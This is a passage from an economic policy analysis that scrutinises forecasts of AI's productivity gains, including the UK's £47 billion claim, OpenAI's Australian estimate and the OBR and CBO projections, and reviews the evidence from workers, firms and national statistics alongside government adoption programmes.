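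The percentage comes from a box by Marina Tavares in the IMF's *Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth* (2024). She used a model of the British economy to compare two scenarios. In one, AI mainly helps workers whose skills complement it, and output ends up almost 10% higher. In the other, AI also raises productivity across the economy, and output ends up 16% higher. She puts the gain at 0.9% to 1.5% a year.

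It contains no figure in pounds. The Digital Insider's *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan* attributes the £47 billion to the Treasury, which probably calculated it from growth of 1.5% a year, or 16% over ten years. British GDP is about £2.9 trillion, 16% of that is about £465 billion, and a tenth of that is close to £47 billion. If so, £47 billion is the amount by which the gain would grow each year, though few readers would understand that from the announcement. By the tenth year, the country would be producing about £470 billion more than it would have without AI.

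"Up to" means that the government used the higher scenario; the lower one would give about £28 billion. "If fully realised" means that the economy has finished adjusting to AI. The IMF expected most of that adjustment to happen in the first decade.

The government also left out how much of the gain depends on extra capital. In the higher scenario TFP rises by almost 4%, so most of the 16% comes from firms using more equipment and software per worker. Firms have to pay for that capital, and the cost should be subtracted before anyone calls the gain a benefit to the country.

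Press reports then repeated the number less carefully. Fortune (2025) reported that AI could be worth £47 billion a year, omitting both "up to" and "if fully realised". ChannelWeb's *UK government unveils multibillion-pound AI investment plan to boost national capacity* reported it as £47 billion over the whole decade. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* had already used the IMF's 1.5 points in its case for AI, alongside a "plausible albeit rapid" scenario in which AI raises up to £40 billion a year in extra tax within ten years.

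IMF staff have since produced a lower estimate. In their baseline, Bellon and colleagues at the IMF find that British output is about 8% higher after ten years and TFP is 1.4% higher. The output gain is half that used for the £47 billion estimate, and the TFP gain is just over a third. Even the 8% depends on the government first fixing planning delays, high energy costs and the shortage of finance for growing firms. Some of the investment would also go on services bought from foreign providers, so the figure may overstate Britain's gain.

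### OpenAI's forecast for Australia

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published an economic blueprint for Australia in 2025. It claimed that AI could add A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, mostly through higher productivity in business, education and government. That is about 4% of Australian GDP.

Gal (2025), in *Big tech says AI will boost the economy by $115 billion*, found little evidence for that forecast. OpenAI pointed out that Australian workers are less productive than American ones and attributed the gap to low investment in digital technology, without ruling out other causes such as the mix of industries. It also described successes at companies such as Moderna and Canva but gave no data on their performance.

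The number had already appeared in 2023, when the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, and Microsoft published a range of A$45 billion to A$115 billion a year by 2030. Kate Pounder, OpenAI's policy representative in Australia, used to run the Tech Council. Gal adds that Pounder is a former business partner of the assistant minister for the digital economy.

OpenAI published its forecast together with a list of policies it wanted, which is a good reason to ask for the inputs, although a company can be right about its own products. BCG has an interest too, since it sells advice on the deeper kind of adoption that raises its estimate from £400 billion to £1 trillion. Unlike OpenAI, BCG published its method, so anyone can change the adoption rate and see how the estimate changes.

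### What the task models leave out

Some critics think Acemoglu's estimate is far too low. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but excludes the most important ones. A task model measures how much AI lowers the cost of work that people already do, so it leaves out drugs that nobody could have discovered before and industries that don't exist yet.

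Faster research would make the biggest difference, because it could raise growth year after year instead of once. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* suggests that even a fairly mild change, with more fields using large amounts of computing to make discoveries, could double the rate of productivity growth. If total factor productivity would otherwise grow by 0.5% a year, doubling that rate would leave it about 5% higher after ten years, nearly eight times the gain Acemoglu estimates. The gap would keep growing after that.

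The inputs are also getting old. In 2026, Bellon and colleagues were still using the 27% saving from experiments published in 2023, with tools far weaker than today's. They acknowledge that current estimates could prove too low, since AI is still improving and may speed up innovation. Their model allows for AI getting cheaper, but not for faster research.

GDP can also miss benefits. Wyonch (2026), in *From Hype to Output*, cites an estimate that better smartphones added about 0.63 percentage points a year to the growth of Americans' welfare without showing up in GDP. Free or very cheap AI tools could have a similar effect.

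These are good reasons not to treat 0.66% as a ceiling, but they don't establish the right number, and including research in a model doesn't necessarily produce a boom. The economists Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in research as well as in production. In their model, growth speeds up over the next 75 years, but "remarkably" slowly. Output is about 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher by 2060. Growth speeds up slowly because tasks depend on one another. If AI designs a hundred new drugs in a week but clinical trials still take years, the trials limit how soon patients can get the drugs.

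The two sides disagree mainly about how fast AI removes such bottlenecks, and experiments on how quickly people write emails or code can't settle this.

### What official forecasters assume

Governments also have official forecasters, whose figures determine how much room there is in the budget. Britain's is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). HM Treasury's *Economic Policy* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, confirms that the OBR makes its own judgements about AI.

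According to Resultsense (2025), the OBR forecast in November 2025 that AI would add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth by 2030. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR thought the boost could reach 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade, but considered this very uncertain. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* gives the OBR's forecast for productivity growth from all causes as 0.7% in 2026, rising to 1.0% in 2030. The 1.5 points that the government attributed to AI alone exceed the OBR's forecast for all causes in either year.

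The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) also includes a boost from generative AI in its projections for 2026 to 2036, which Lawder and Cowan put at about 0.1 percentage points a year. With slower immigration holding back the workforce, the CBO expects the economy to grow by 1.8% a year, while the Trump administration expects 3.0%, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. The gap matters beyond the budget because the administration has used the prospect of an AI productivity boom to argue for lower interest rates.

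| Forecast | Measure | Approximate addition to annual growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | 0.07 |
| CBO, from Lawder and Cowan | US productivity | 0.1 |
| OBR, from Resultsense | UK productivity | 0.2 by 2030 |
| BCG | UK labour productivity | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, for the OECD | UK and US labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Bellon and colleagues | UK output | 0.8 |
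| IMF (2024) | UK output | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, from Wyonch | US labour productivity | 1.5 |

The rows are not quite comparable, because the same improvement gives a larger figure when measured as labour productivity or output than as TFP. Using BCG's conversion, Acemoglu's 0.07 would become about 0.12, and Goldman Sachs's figure would still be twelve times as large.

The official forecasters' figures are among the lowest in the table, at least for the next few years. They may well be too cautious, given how fast AI is improving. But overestimating growth does more harm than underestimating it. If growth is higher than forecast, the government has extra revenue to spend. If it has already committed revenue from a boom that doesn't happen, it has to borrow, raise taxes or cut spending. As of April 2026, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, could not yet see AI's productivity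 gains in economy-wide data, according to New Kerala's *AI Boom's Productivity Paradox*.

### Why a forecast for AI is not a forecast for a subsidy

The forecasts in the table compare an economy that has AI with one that does not, but the case for a subsidy rests only on the gain the subsidy would add. Even if the most optimistic forecast is right, a government cannot tell from it whether to subsidise AI.

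In BCG's lower scenario, AI adds £400 billion to British GDP over the decade, and about £78 billion a year by the end of it. The £400 billion is the same whether or not a public adoption programme caused any of it. If a programme caused every firm to take up AI three months earlier than it otherwise would, the programme would be responsible for roughly a quarter of the final year's gain, or about £20 billion over the decade, before counting its costs. If firms would have adopted AI just as quickly without the programme, it would be responsible for none of the gain.

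The link between public spending and the forecast gains is even weaker for data centres. Most of the gains come from using AI, wherever the servers are, and a law firm in Leeds can use a model that runs in Ireland or Virginia. A tax exemption that moves a data centre to Britain might have other benefits, but the law firm's productivity should not be counted among them.

Bellon and colleagues are unusual in estimating the effects of policies separately from the effect of AI. They find that halving the uncertainty about what regulation allows would raise British output by 1.7 percentage points after ten years, on top of the 8% increase in their baseline. Halving the extra pay that AI specialists command, by training or admitting more of them, would add 1.6 points. Both estimates assume that the policy succeeds, which would be difficult. Halving the extra pay, for example, would require about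 43% more specialists by the tenth year.

Subsidies do worse than the regulatory reform in the same model. Bellon and colleagues tested a subsidy for AI adoption, set to give about the same early benefit as the reform. Its later benefits were much smaller because the researchers expect the price of AI to keep falling quickly anyway, so the government would be helping to pay a cost that matters less and less.

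## What AI use has done for productivity so far

Economists base many growth forecasts on experiments with individual workers. There is now evidence from firms and whole countries too, and AI's effect tends to look smaller for firms than for workers, and smaller still for countries. AI can make people much faster at a particular job, yet most executives have noticed no effect on their firm's productivity. Productivity growth has picked up in the United States, but economists disagree about how much of the increase comes from AI.

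### Workers

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents. Their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. It did so in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

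Cui and colleagues (2025) studied 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies randomly chose which developers would get an AI tool that suggests code as they type. Developers who used it completed about 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the support assistant predates ChatGPT and the coding tool could complete a function but not carry out a project.

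In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers do 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

In February 2026 METR reported on a second round with newer tools. This time AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for developers from the first study and 4% for new recruits, although neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The true gains are probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This problem is likely to get worse as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it.

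Randomly assigning AI to some workers and not others is the best way to measure its effect on a task, because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. But researchers tend to pick jobs whose output is easy to count, and they rarely see what happens to the rest of the firm. Gains in ordinary work seem to be smaller. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots and linked their answers to employment records. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours.

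### From saved time to extra output

Much of the drop arises because employees use AI for only a small part of their working week. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that American employees used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week around the end of 2025, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI makes people 15% more productive during those hours, their total output rises by about 0.7%. With the 26% gain from the coding experiments, it rises by 1.2%.

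Fortune (2026) reports much larger savings, citing research from the London School of Economics in which employees in some professions could save an entire workday a week. To save eight hours from 1.8 hours of use, a worker would need to do more than five hours' work in each hour with AI. Some people may manage that, but it can't have been typical. However, hours of use are becoming a worse guide to time saved, because an AI agent can now work on its own while the employee does something else.

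Saved time also has to turn into output. A lawyer who finishes a contract an hour early might take on more work, check the contract again or go home. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume people use all the time they save productively. BCG's British forecast is one of them. The rest of the firm may also fail to keep up. If developers write a quarter more code but the same number of colleagues review it, the code waits for review.

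A firm's gain can also come at another firm's expense. An estate agency that uses AI to write better adverts may win clients from a rival. Revenue per employee then rises at one agency and falls at the other, and the country may gain very little.

### What executives report

The survey mentioned at the start, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), covered nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. According to the NBER summary, 89% saw no effect of AI on labour productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%.

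The same executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years. That is more than Acemoglu's estimate implies for a whole decade, even after converting his estimate to labour productivity as BCG does. But they also expected to employ 0.7% fewer people, so their output would rise by only about 0.8%. The country would get the rest of the benefit only if the people they no longer employed found productive work elsewhere. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.3%, while American employees expected 0.9%.

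The survey covered firms of different sizes and industries in each country, so it is good evidence of what managers have noticed, but weaker evidence of AI's actual effects. A manager can't see how the firm would have performed without AI, and a gain of half a percent is easy to miss among changes in prices, staff and customers. The answers also date from November 2025 to January 2026, before the release of today's most capable tools.

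Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed about 750 executives, mostly finance chiefs of American firms, at around the same time. They measured the gain in two ways:

- Executives estimated directly how much AI had changed output per worker. The average for 2025 was 1.8%, according to the March version of the paper by Baslandze and colleagues.
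- Executives also estimated how much AI had changed revenue and employment. Dividing one by the other implied a gain of only about 0.6%.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects delay, because better products and faster decisions take time to bring in revenue. But executives may also overestimate what AI does for them, as the developers in METR's study did. Later surveys should help to settle this by showing whether the revenue arrives.

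Both figures are also less precise than they look, because the executives chose from bands such as "increased somewhat (1 to 5%)", which the researchers counted as 3%. If six in ten picked that band and everyone else reported no change, the average would be 1.8%.

The survey also helps explain why the gains are small, since most firms were spending very little on AI. The median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on it in 2026, and the median large firm $258. More than half of AI spending went on running costs such as subscriptions and training. Executives expected the implied gain to grow to 1.6% at small firms and 2.4% at large ones in 2026.

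The firms with the largest gains were mainly those using AI to improve their products or reach customers, rather than to cut costs. This is good news for workers who fear losing their jobs, but it makes the national benefit harder to estimate, because some of the extra customers presumably came from competitors.

### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

Company accounts are less subjective than executives' impressions, but firms that use AI differ from other firms in many ways. Using an official survey of French firms, Calvino and Fontanelli found that AI users were more productive on average, but largely because firms that were already productive and had good digital systems were more likely to use AI. Once they adjusted for this, only firms that developed their own AI were still more productive, not those that bought it.

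A government can subsidise a struggling firm's software, but the software does not come with the data, skills and management found in firms that already use it successfully.

Other comparisons have the same problem. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, describes a study by Tania Babina and colleagues of firms that hired more AI specialists between 2018 and 2024. Firms where the specialists' share of the workforce grew much faster (by one standard deviation) had 7.5 percentage points more growth in total factor productivity over the six years. But a firm that is already growing quickly can more easily afford AI specialists, so the growth may have led to the hiring.

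*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score about 500 of the largest listed American companies on AI adoption, from 1 to 5, based on their annual reports to the financial regulator. By 2025, 21% of the companies scored 4 or 5, and two thirds of these high scorers were technology companies. In 2022, only 5% of companies had scored that high. The study found no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee. It did find a link with profit margins, but the scoring may contribute to it. A company gets the top score if it describes AI as central to its strategy and financial performance, and companies are probably more likely to write that when business is good. The paper presents its results as descriptive.

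*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious attempt to correct for selection. It covers more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. For each European firm, it measures how often similar American firms used AI. American adoption should reflect how useful AI is to that kind of firm, and it can't be the result of good management at the European firm. Using this method, the paper estimates that AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with no fall in employment. That estimate will be too high if the kinds of firm that adopt AI fastest in America are also becoming more productive than others in Europe for some other reason, which is hard to check.

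A 4% gain at each firm that uses AI amounts to a modest gain for the whole economy. About 20% of EU firms use AI, so output per hour would rise by around 0.8% if those firms were of average size. They tend to be larger, so the increase would be somewhat higher. Aldasoro and colleagues also found that the gains depended on spending on software, data and training, and went mainly to medium and large firms. Public adoption programmes often target small firms, which gained less.

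*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviews 44 recent studies of firms and describes AI's effects on productivity as positive on average but still limited. Castellacci thinks estimates vary so much partly because "using AI" can mean very different things. Only four of the 44 studies recorded what the firms were using AI for.

### National productivity

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the official figures in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year, and the actual rise in the quarter was about 0.9%. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than in the same quarter of 2025, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1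 percent*.

The annual figure is the better guide, because quarterly figures fluctuate and statisticians often revise them. In the same release, the bureau raised its estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, so the revision of 0.7 percentage points is as large as the whole improvement economists are trying to explain.

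The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) puts recent productivity growth a little higher, at 2.5% a year since the start of 2023, using figures for the whole business sector. According to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), economists at the bank estimated that investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 percentage points a year to this growth, nearly double their contribution in the previous 18 years.

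| Percentage points a year | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More investment, and heavier use of workers and equipment | about 0.7 | 1.3 | about 0.6 |
| Everything else | about 0.8 | 1.2 | about 0.4 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Most of the benefit of using AI should appear in the second row, which includes gains from better methods. Growth in that row has sped up by only about 0.4 points, and AI is only one possible reason. AI may also account for some of the first row, because the investment counted there includes data centres.

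Total factor productivity would be a cleaner measure, but the official figures arrive late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, published in November 2026, covers 2025.

Economists who doubt that AI is the main cause of the productivity acceleration can point to its timing. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago dates its start to the middle of 2022 in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). ChatGPT didn't come out until that November, and spending on AI was still small compared with the economy. More people had also been changing jobs and starting businesses since the pandemic, which could have raised productivity without AI. Still, AI could now be sustaining an acceleration that something else started, and Syverson finds this more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

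Syverson also compared industries. If AI is responsible, productivity growth should have sped up most in the industries that use AI most. It did, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be chance. Retail is the main exception, because it uses little AI but improved a lot. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that leaving out an industry that doesn't fit the pattern puts him "on thin statistical ice".

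Productivity can also rise for a while without any new technology if firms get more out of existing staff because they can't or won't hire. Output grew by 3.7% in the third quarter while hours worked rose by only 0.1%. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics links the slow growth in hours to weak hiring and a labour force that is barely growing.

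In February 2026, the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* reviewed studies of the whole economy and reported that most had found only limited evidence of an AI effect. In July, researchers at the Federal Reserve (2026) also saw limited signs of a broad transformation in output or employment, even though financial markets were reacting strongly to news about AI.

British output per hour also rose, by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026). That is well above the 0.7% that the Office for Budget Responsibility forecast for 2026, but the statistics office has since changed how it measures hours worked. Output per hour has risen by 8.8% since 2019 on the new method and by 3.4% on the old one. This gap of 5.4 percentage points is larger than most estimates of AI's effect on productivity so far.

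### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP without making any user more productive, because building a data centre counts as investment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that the American economy grew at an annualised 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Business investment grew at 12.7%, its fastest pace since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%.

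Much of that equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips and servers, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $70 million for imports, so GDP rises by $30 million. In Britain, even if companies invest all of the £68 billion they have pledged, a good part of it will go to chipmakers overseas and so will not add to British GDP.

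Some of the remaining $30 million may also be displacement, if the builders would otherwise have worked on houses. American housing investment fell at an annualised 3.3% in the same quarter, which Rainey attributes to data centres squeezing out home building. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also describes lower housing investment as offsetting the surge in data centres for now.

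Data centre construction also adds to growth only while spending on it is increasing. If companies spend $400 billion one year and $500 billion the next, the extra $100 billion, minus any resulting increase in imports, adds to growth. If they spend another $500 billion the year after, construction adds nothing to growth that year. If spending then falls back to $400 billion, it reduces growth.

A finished data centre also produces output, because its owner sells computing, and this can look like a productivity boom. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the American information sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% for the economy as a whole. The sector had averaged 7.68% a year since 2010.

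The sector includes software publishers, which use AI heavily, and data centres, which have very few workers. If a company opens a billion-dollar data centre with 150 staff, output per worker in the sector rises even if nobody in publishing or telecoms has changed how they work. The St. Louis Fed suggests only that the figures may be an early sign of gains from AI.

This small sector can still noticeably affect the national figures. It employs 1.8% of American workers, but they each produce about four times the average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. Growing six percentage points faster than usual would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. Much of the national acceleration could therefore come from companies that supply AI and computing, and much less from the offices, shops and hospitals that use them.

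A rise in GDP during a construction boom is weak evidence that AI is improving the rest of the economy, because the growth may come from the construction itself. That growth ends when building slows, whereas growth from using AI can continue for as long as people find better ways to work with it.

### The productivity J-curve

Supporters of AI explain the modest results so far by arguing that new technologies with uses almost everywhere, such as electricity and computers, bring little benefit until firms retrain staff and reorganise their work. Official statistics mostly don't count this work as investment, so they understate productivity at first and overstate it later, which produces a J-shaped curve on a graph.

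Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce £10 million a year, and ten of them are taken off their normal work for a year to redesign the business around AI. Output falls to £9 million, and statisticians record a 10% drop in productivity. They would have counted a warehouse as output if the ten had spent the year building one, but they don't count a better-organised business, although it may be worth just as much.

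The next year, everyone goes back to normal work and output rises to £11.5 million. The statisticians see the same staff and equipment producing much more, so they record a big increase in total factor productivity. Some of that increase is the return on the previous year's redesign, so the measured gain is larger than the true one.

Castellacci describes a case of this kind of work at the consultancy KPMG, which in 2025 connected an AI assistant to 200,000 pages of its records of past software projects. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants said they saved about 90 minutes a day. Any competitor could buy the same assistant, but KPMG had to work out which of its documents were worth including. That preparation was an investment, though it would rarely appear as one in national statistics.

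Syverson developed the J-curve theory with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. In his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, he writes that with earlier technologies the understatement of productivity could last well over a decade and add up to more than 10%. Slow growth in measured productivity would therefore not prove that AI has failed.

How far the statistics now understate productivity depends on how much firms are investing in reorganisation. The average American worker produces roughly $143,000 a year, so the $357 per employee that the median small firm planned to spend on AI is about 0.25% of average output. If the staff time spent on reorganising is worth about the same as the AI spending, the statistics leave out about 0.25% of output, rising to 2.5% if it is worth ten times as much. Nobody has measured this well enough to say which figure is closer, though the shallow adoption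 that Baslandze and colleagues found suggests the lower one for typical firms.

The theory can become an excuse for any result. If productivity grows slowly, a supporter can say that the economy is at the bottom of the J, and if it grows quickly, that AI is working. Slow growth alone can't refute it, but other observations would count heavily against it:

- Firms turn out to be spending little time or money on retraining and reorganisation, so there is no large hidden investment.
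- Firms that reorganised around AI early are no more productive, several years later, than similar firms that did not.
- Firms finish most of their reorganisation, and measured productivity still doesn't speed up.

The evidence on these points is mixed. Among S&P 500 companies, Yu and colleagues found a J-shaped pattern in profit margins as companies moved from no AI adoption to deep adoption. They found no such pattern in revenue per employee, which is closer to what the theory is about. American productivity has also been growing faster than in the 2010s, whereas the bottom of a J should look like a slowdown. Something else could be raising productivity and hiding the dip, but in that case the faster growth isn't evidence of a benefit from AI either.

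A government can reasonably cite the J-curve when it asks for patience with an AI adoption programme. But it should decide in advance which firms it will compare and by what year it expects to see a difference. Otherwise it could keep asking for patience indefinitely.

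## Programmes to speed up AI use in business and government

Governments want private firms and their own offices to use more AI, though they can only encourage the firms to do so. Studies of firms suggest that neither businesses nor government offices will gain much from software alone, because the benefits have gone mainly to organisations that also spent on data, training and reorganisation.

### Why pay firms to adopt AI

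The usual argument for a subsidy is that small firms lack the information and skills to choose AI well. A joinery business with twelve staff employs nobody to compare software, and a bad purchase costs it a larger share of its income than it would a supermarket chain.

Supporters also argue that early users teach later ones. If one joiner discovers that AI can price a staircase from a photograph, or that it can't, other joiners can learn this for free. Because the first joiner bears the whole cost of the experiment, too few will try. This is a market failure, but it supports only a narrow kind of subsidy, which pays firms to test uses that are new to their trade on condition that they publish the results. It doesn't support subsidising chatbot subscriptions that are already common, because other firms learn nothing from them.

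The price of AI is a weaker reason for public spending, because it is already falling. Skills and regulation may matter more. Using a model of the British economy, Bellon and colleagues found that halving regulatory constraints and increasing the supply of AI skills could together raise AI's boost to output by two thirds.

### Vouchers, advice, training and tax relief

Under a voucher scheme, the government pays part of a firm's bill for approved software or advice, usually up to a cap. Britain's Help to Grow: Digital scheme, which opened in January 2022, paid half the price of approved accounting, sales and customer-management software, up to £5,000. Ministers hoped to reach 100,000 small firms but closed the scheme after about a year because so few used it.

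Some of the best evidence on vouchers comes from schemes that awarded them by lottery. In *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* (2006), Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg studied Dutch vouchers worth up to €7,500 for commissioning research from public institutes. Of every ten vouchers, eight paid for a project that the firm would not otherwise have commissioned, one paid for a project that would have gone ahead anyway, and one went unused. The but-for share was therefore about 80%, compared with the 2% to 25% that Bartik found for American location incentives.

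But firms that buy something new do not always gain from it. In Manchester, Nesta's *Creative Credits* (2013) followed 150 small firms that won £4,000 vouchers for services such as web design, video and marketing. Six months after the projects ended, these firms were more innovative than firms that had missed out, and their sales had grown faster. After twelve months, the difference was no longer statistically significant, which a six-month evaluation would have missed.

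Advice centres send someone to look at how a firm works, or let the firm try equipment before it buys. The EU has a network of them, the European Digital Innovation Hubs, and is turning them into AI centres. The United States has offered a similar service to manufacturers for decades. Jarmin (1999), in *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension on Productivity Growth*, found that labour productivity grew 3.4% to 16% more over five years at plants that took the advice than at plants that did not. Managers who ask for advice are probably keener to improve than those who don't, and Jarmin could only partly adjust for this.

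AI can also give the advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom got access to an AI mentor by text message. On average, the mentor made no difference to business results. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The mentor used GPT-4, which is now very old, so the effects of newer models may differ in size. But the result is a reason to doubt programmes that aim AI at the weakest firms, since these may be least able to tell good advice from bad.

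The argument for training programmes is that employers train too little because staff can leave. In Britain, Narayan (2026), in *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update on the AI Opportunities*, raised the target for free AI training from 7.5 million workers to 10 million. A government with that many places to fill could measure the effect cheaply by choosing at random which employers get extra help with training this year and which next year, then comparing their output before the second group gets help.

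Tax relief requires the least administration, but it suits AI badly. Suppose a firm pays tax at 25% and buys a £10,000 server, which it would normally deduct from its profits over four years. Deducting the whole cost at once saves it £2,500 in tax now instead of £625 a year. The total is the same, so the firm gains only from having the money earlier. It would gain nothing on a £10,000 AI subscription, because firms can generally already deduct running costs in the year they pay them. Running costs make up more than half of what American firms spend on AI. To help subscribers, the government would have to let them deduct more than they spent, and every firm that already subscribes would claim it too. A start-up with no profits would get no benefit unless the government paid the relief in cash.

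Tax relief can still change what firms buy. Between 2000 and 2004, small British firms could deduct the full cost of computers and software in the first year. In *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do* (2017), Gaggl and Wright compared firms just under the size limit with firms just over it. Qualifying firms invested more, and the new technology mainly increased demand for non-routine mental work.

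These evaluations suggest that governments can get small firms to buy things they otherwise wouldn't. The evidence that these purchases make firms more productive is patchier, and most of it is about technologies much older than current AI.

### Canada's adoption gap

A government has to decide whether its firms are using too little AI before it chooses a policy. Canada's 2026 strategy assumes that they are. At its launch, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that just 12% of the country's businesses use AI, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, set a target of 60%.

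The law professor Michael Geist thinks the government made the problem look worse than it is. In *Outdated Data and Dubious Comparisons*, he points out that Statistics Canada had published a newer figure of 19.2% only days before the launch. He says this is roughly in line with other rich countries.

| Share of firms using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | – | 6.1% | 12.2% | 19.2% |
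| OECD countries with data | 8.7% | 14.2% | 20.2% | – |
| EU, firms with ten or more employees | – | 13.5% | 19.95% | – |

Geist is right that the figure is out of date, but he compares Canada in 2026 with other countries in 2025. In 2025, Canada was about eight percentage points behind. On these figures, it trails the OECD average by a little over a year.

Even that gap partly reflects which firms each survey covers. The Canadian survey includes businesses with one to four employees, which are less likely to use AI, while the European one leaves out firms with fewer than ten. If 15% of the smallest firms and 25% of the rest used AI in both places, and the smallest made up 60% of all firms, a survey of every firm would put AI use at 19%, and one of only the larger firms would put it at 25%. The strategy's starkest comparison has an extreme form of this flaw, because it sets 8% of small and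 medium-sized Canadian firms against 26% in Germany and 29% to 42% in the Nordic countries, where the figures include large companies.

Estimates of AI use also depend on how the survey question is worded. Statistics Canada asks whether a business uses AI to produce goods or deliver services. The Canadian Federation of Independent Business found that 45% of businesses use generative AI at least occasionally, and in a KPMG survey 93% of business leaders said their organisations used AI in some form.

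The strategy and Geist also disagree about why the other firms hold back. The strategy calls low literacy and low trust the "binding constraints", while Geist concludes that most non-adopters lack a convincing use for AI. In an earlier Statistics Canada survey, 78.1% of businesses with no plans to adopt AI said that it wasn't relevant to them, and only 8.1% mentioned privacy or security. Use also varies by industry, from 42.3% in information and culture to 9.2% in construction and 4.5% in agriculture. Geist may be right, but low literacy could produce the same survey answers, because a builder who doesn't know what AI can do would also call it irrelevant. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. A trial could do so by offering advice to a random sample of builders who call AI irrelevant and counting how many then find a use for it.

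The 60% target is close to useless as a test of the strategy. Canadian adoption rose by seven percentage points in the past year, and at that pace it would reach 60% in about six years even if the strategy had no effect. Statistics Canada is also discontinuing the survey and will not publish business data from its replacement until 2027. When the US Census Bureau broadened its question, measured adoption rose from single digits to between 17% and 20%, so a new questionnaire could move Canada's measured rate towards the target without any firm changing its use of AI.

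### Britain's £45 billion

If public bodies are slow to adopt AI, the government is responsible. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, surveyed 87 British public bodies and found that 37% had deployed AI by about 2024, typically for one or two uses.

The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) gives the main estimate of what Britain could gain, over £45 billion a year in "unrealised savings and productivity benefits". DSIT's *GDS response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Call for Evidence* gives a range of £45 billion to £87 billion, or 4% to 7% of public spending. The estimate covers all digital technology. Richard Pope, a former civil servant, told MPs that AI had "become synonymous with savings", although better-designed services and ordinary software could produce some of those savings.

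According to DSIT's *Electronic Government* (2025), £36 billion would come from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. (These add up to £46 billion rather than the stated total, presumably because of rounding.) The fraud figure is ambitious. DSIT's example of success, a set of data-sharing powers over debt and fraud, has saved £137 million in total since Parliament passed it.

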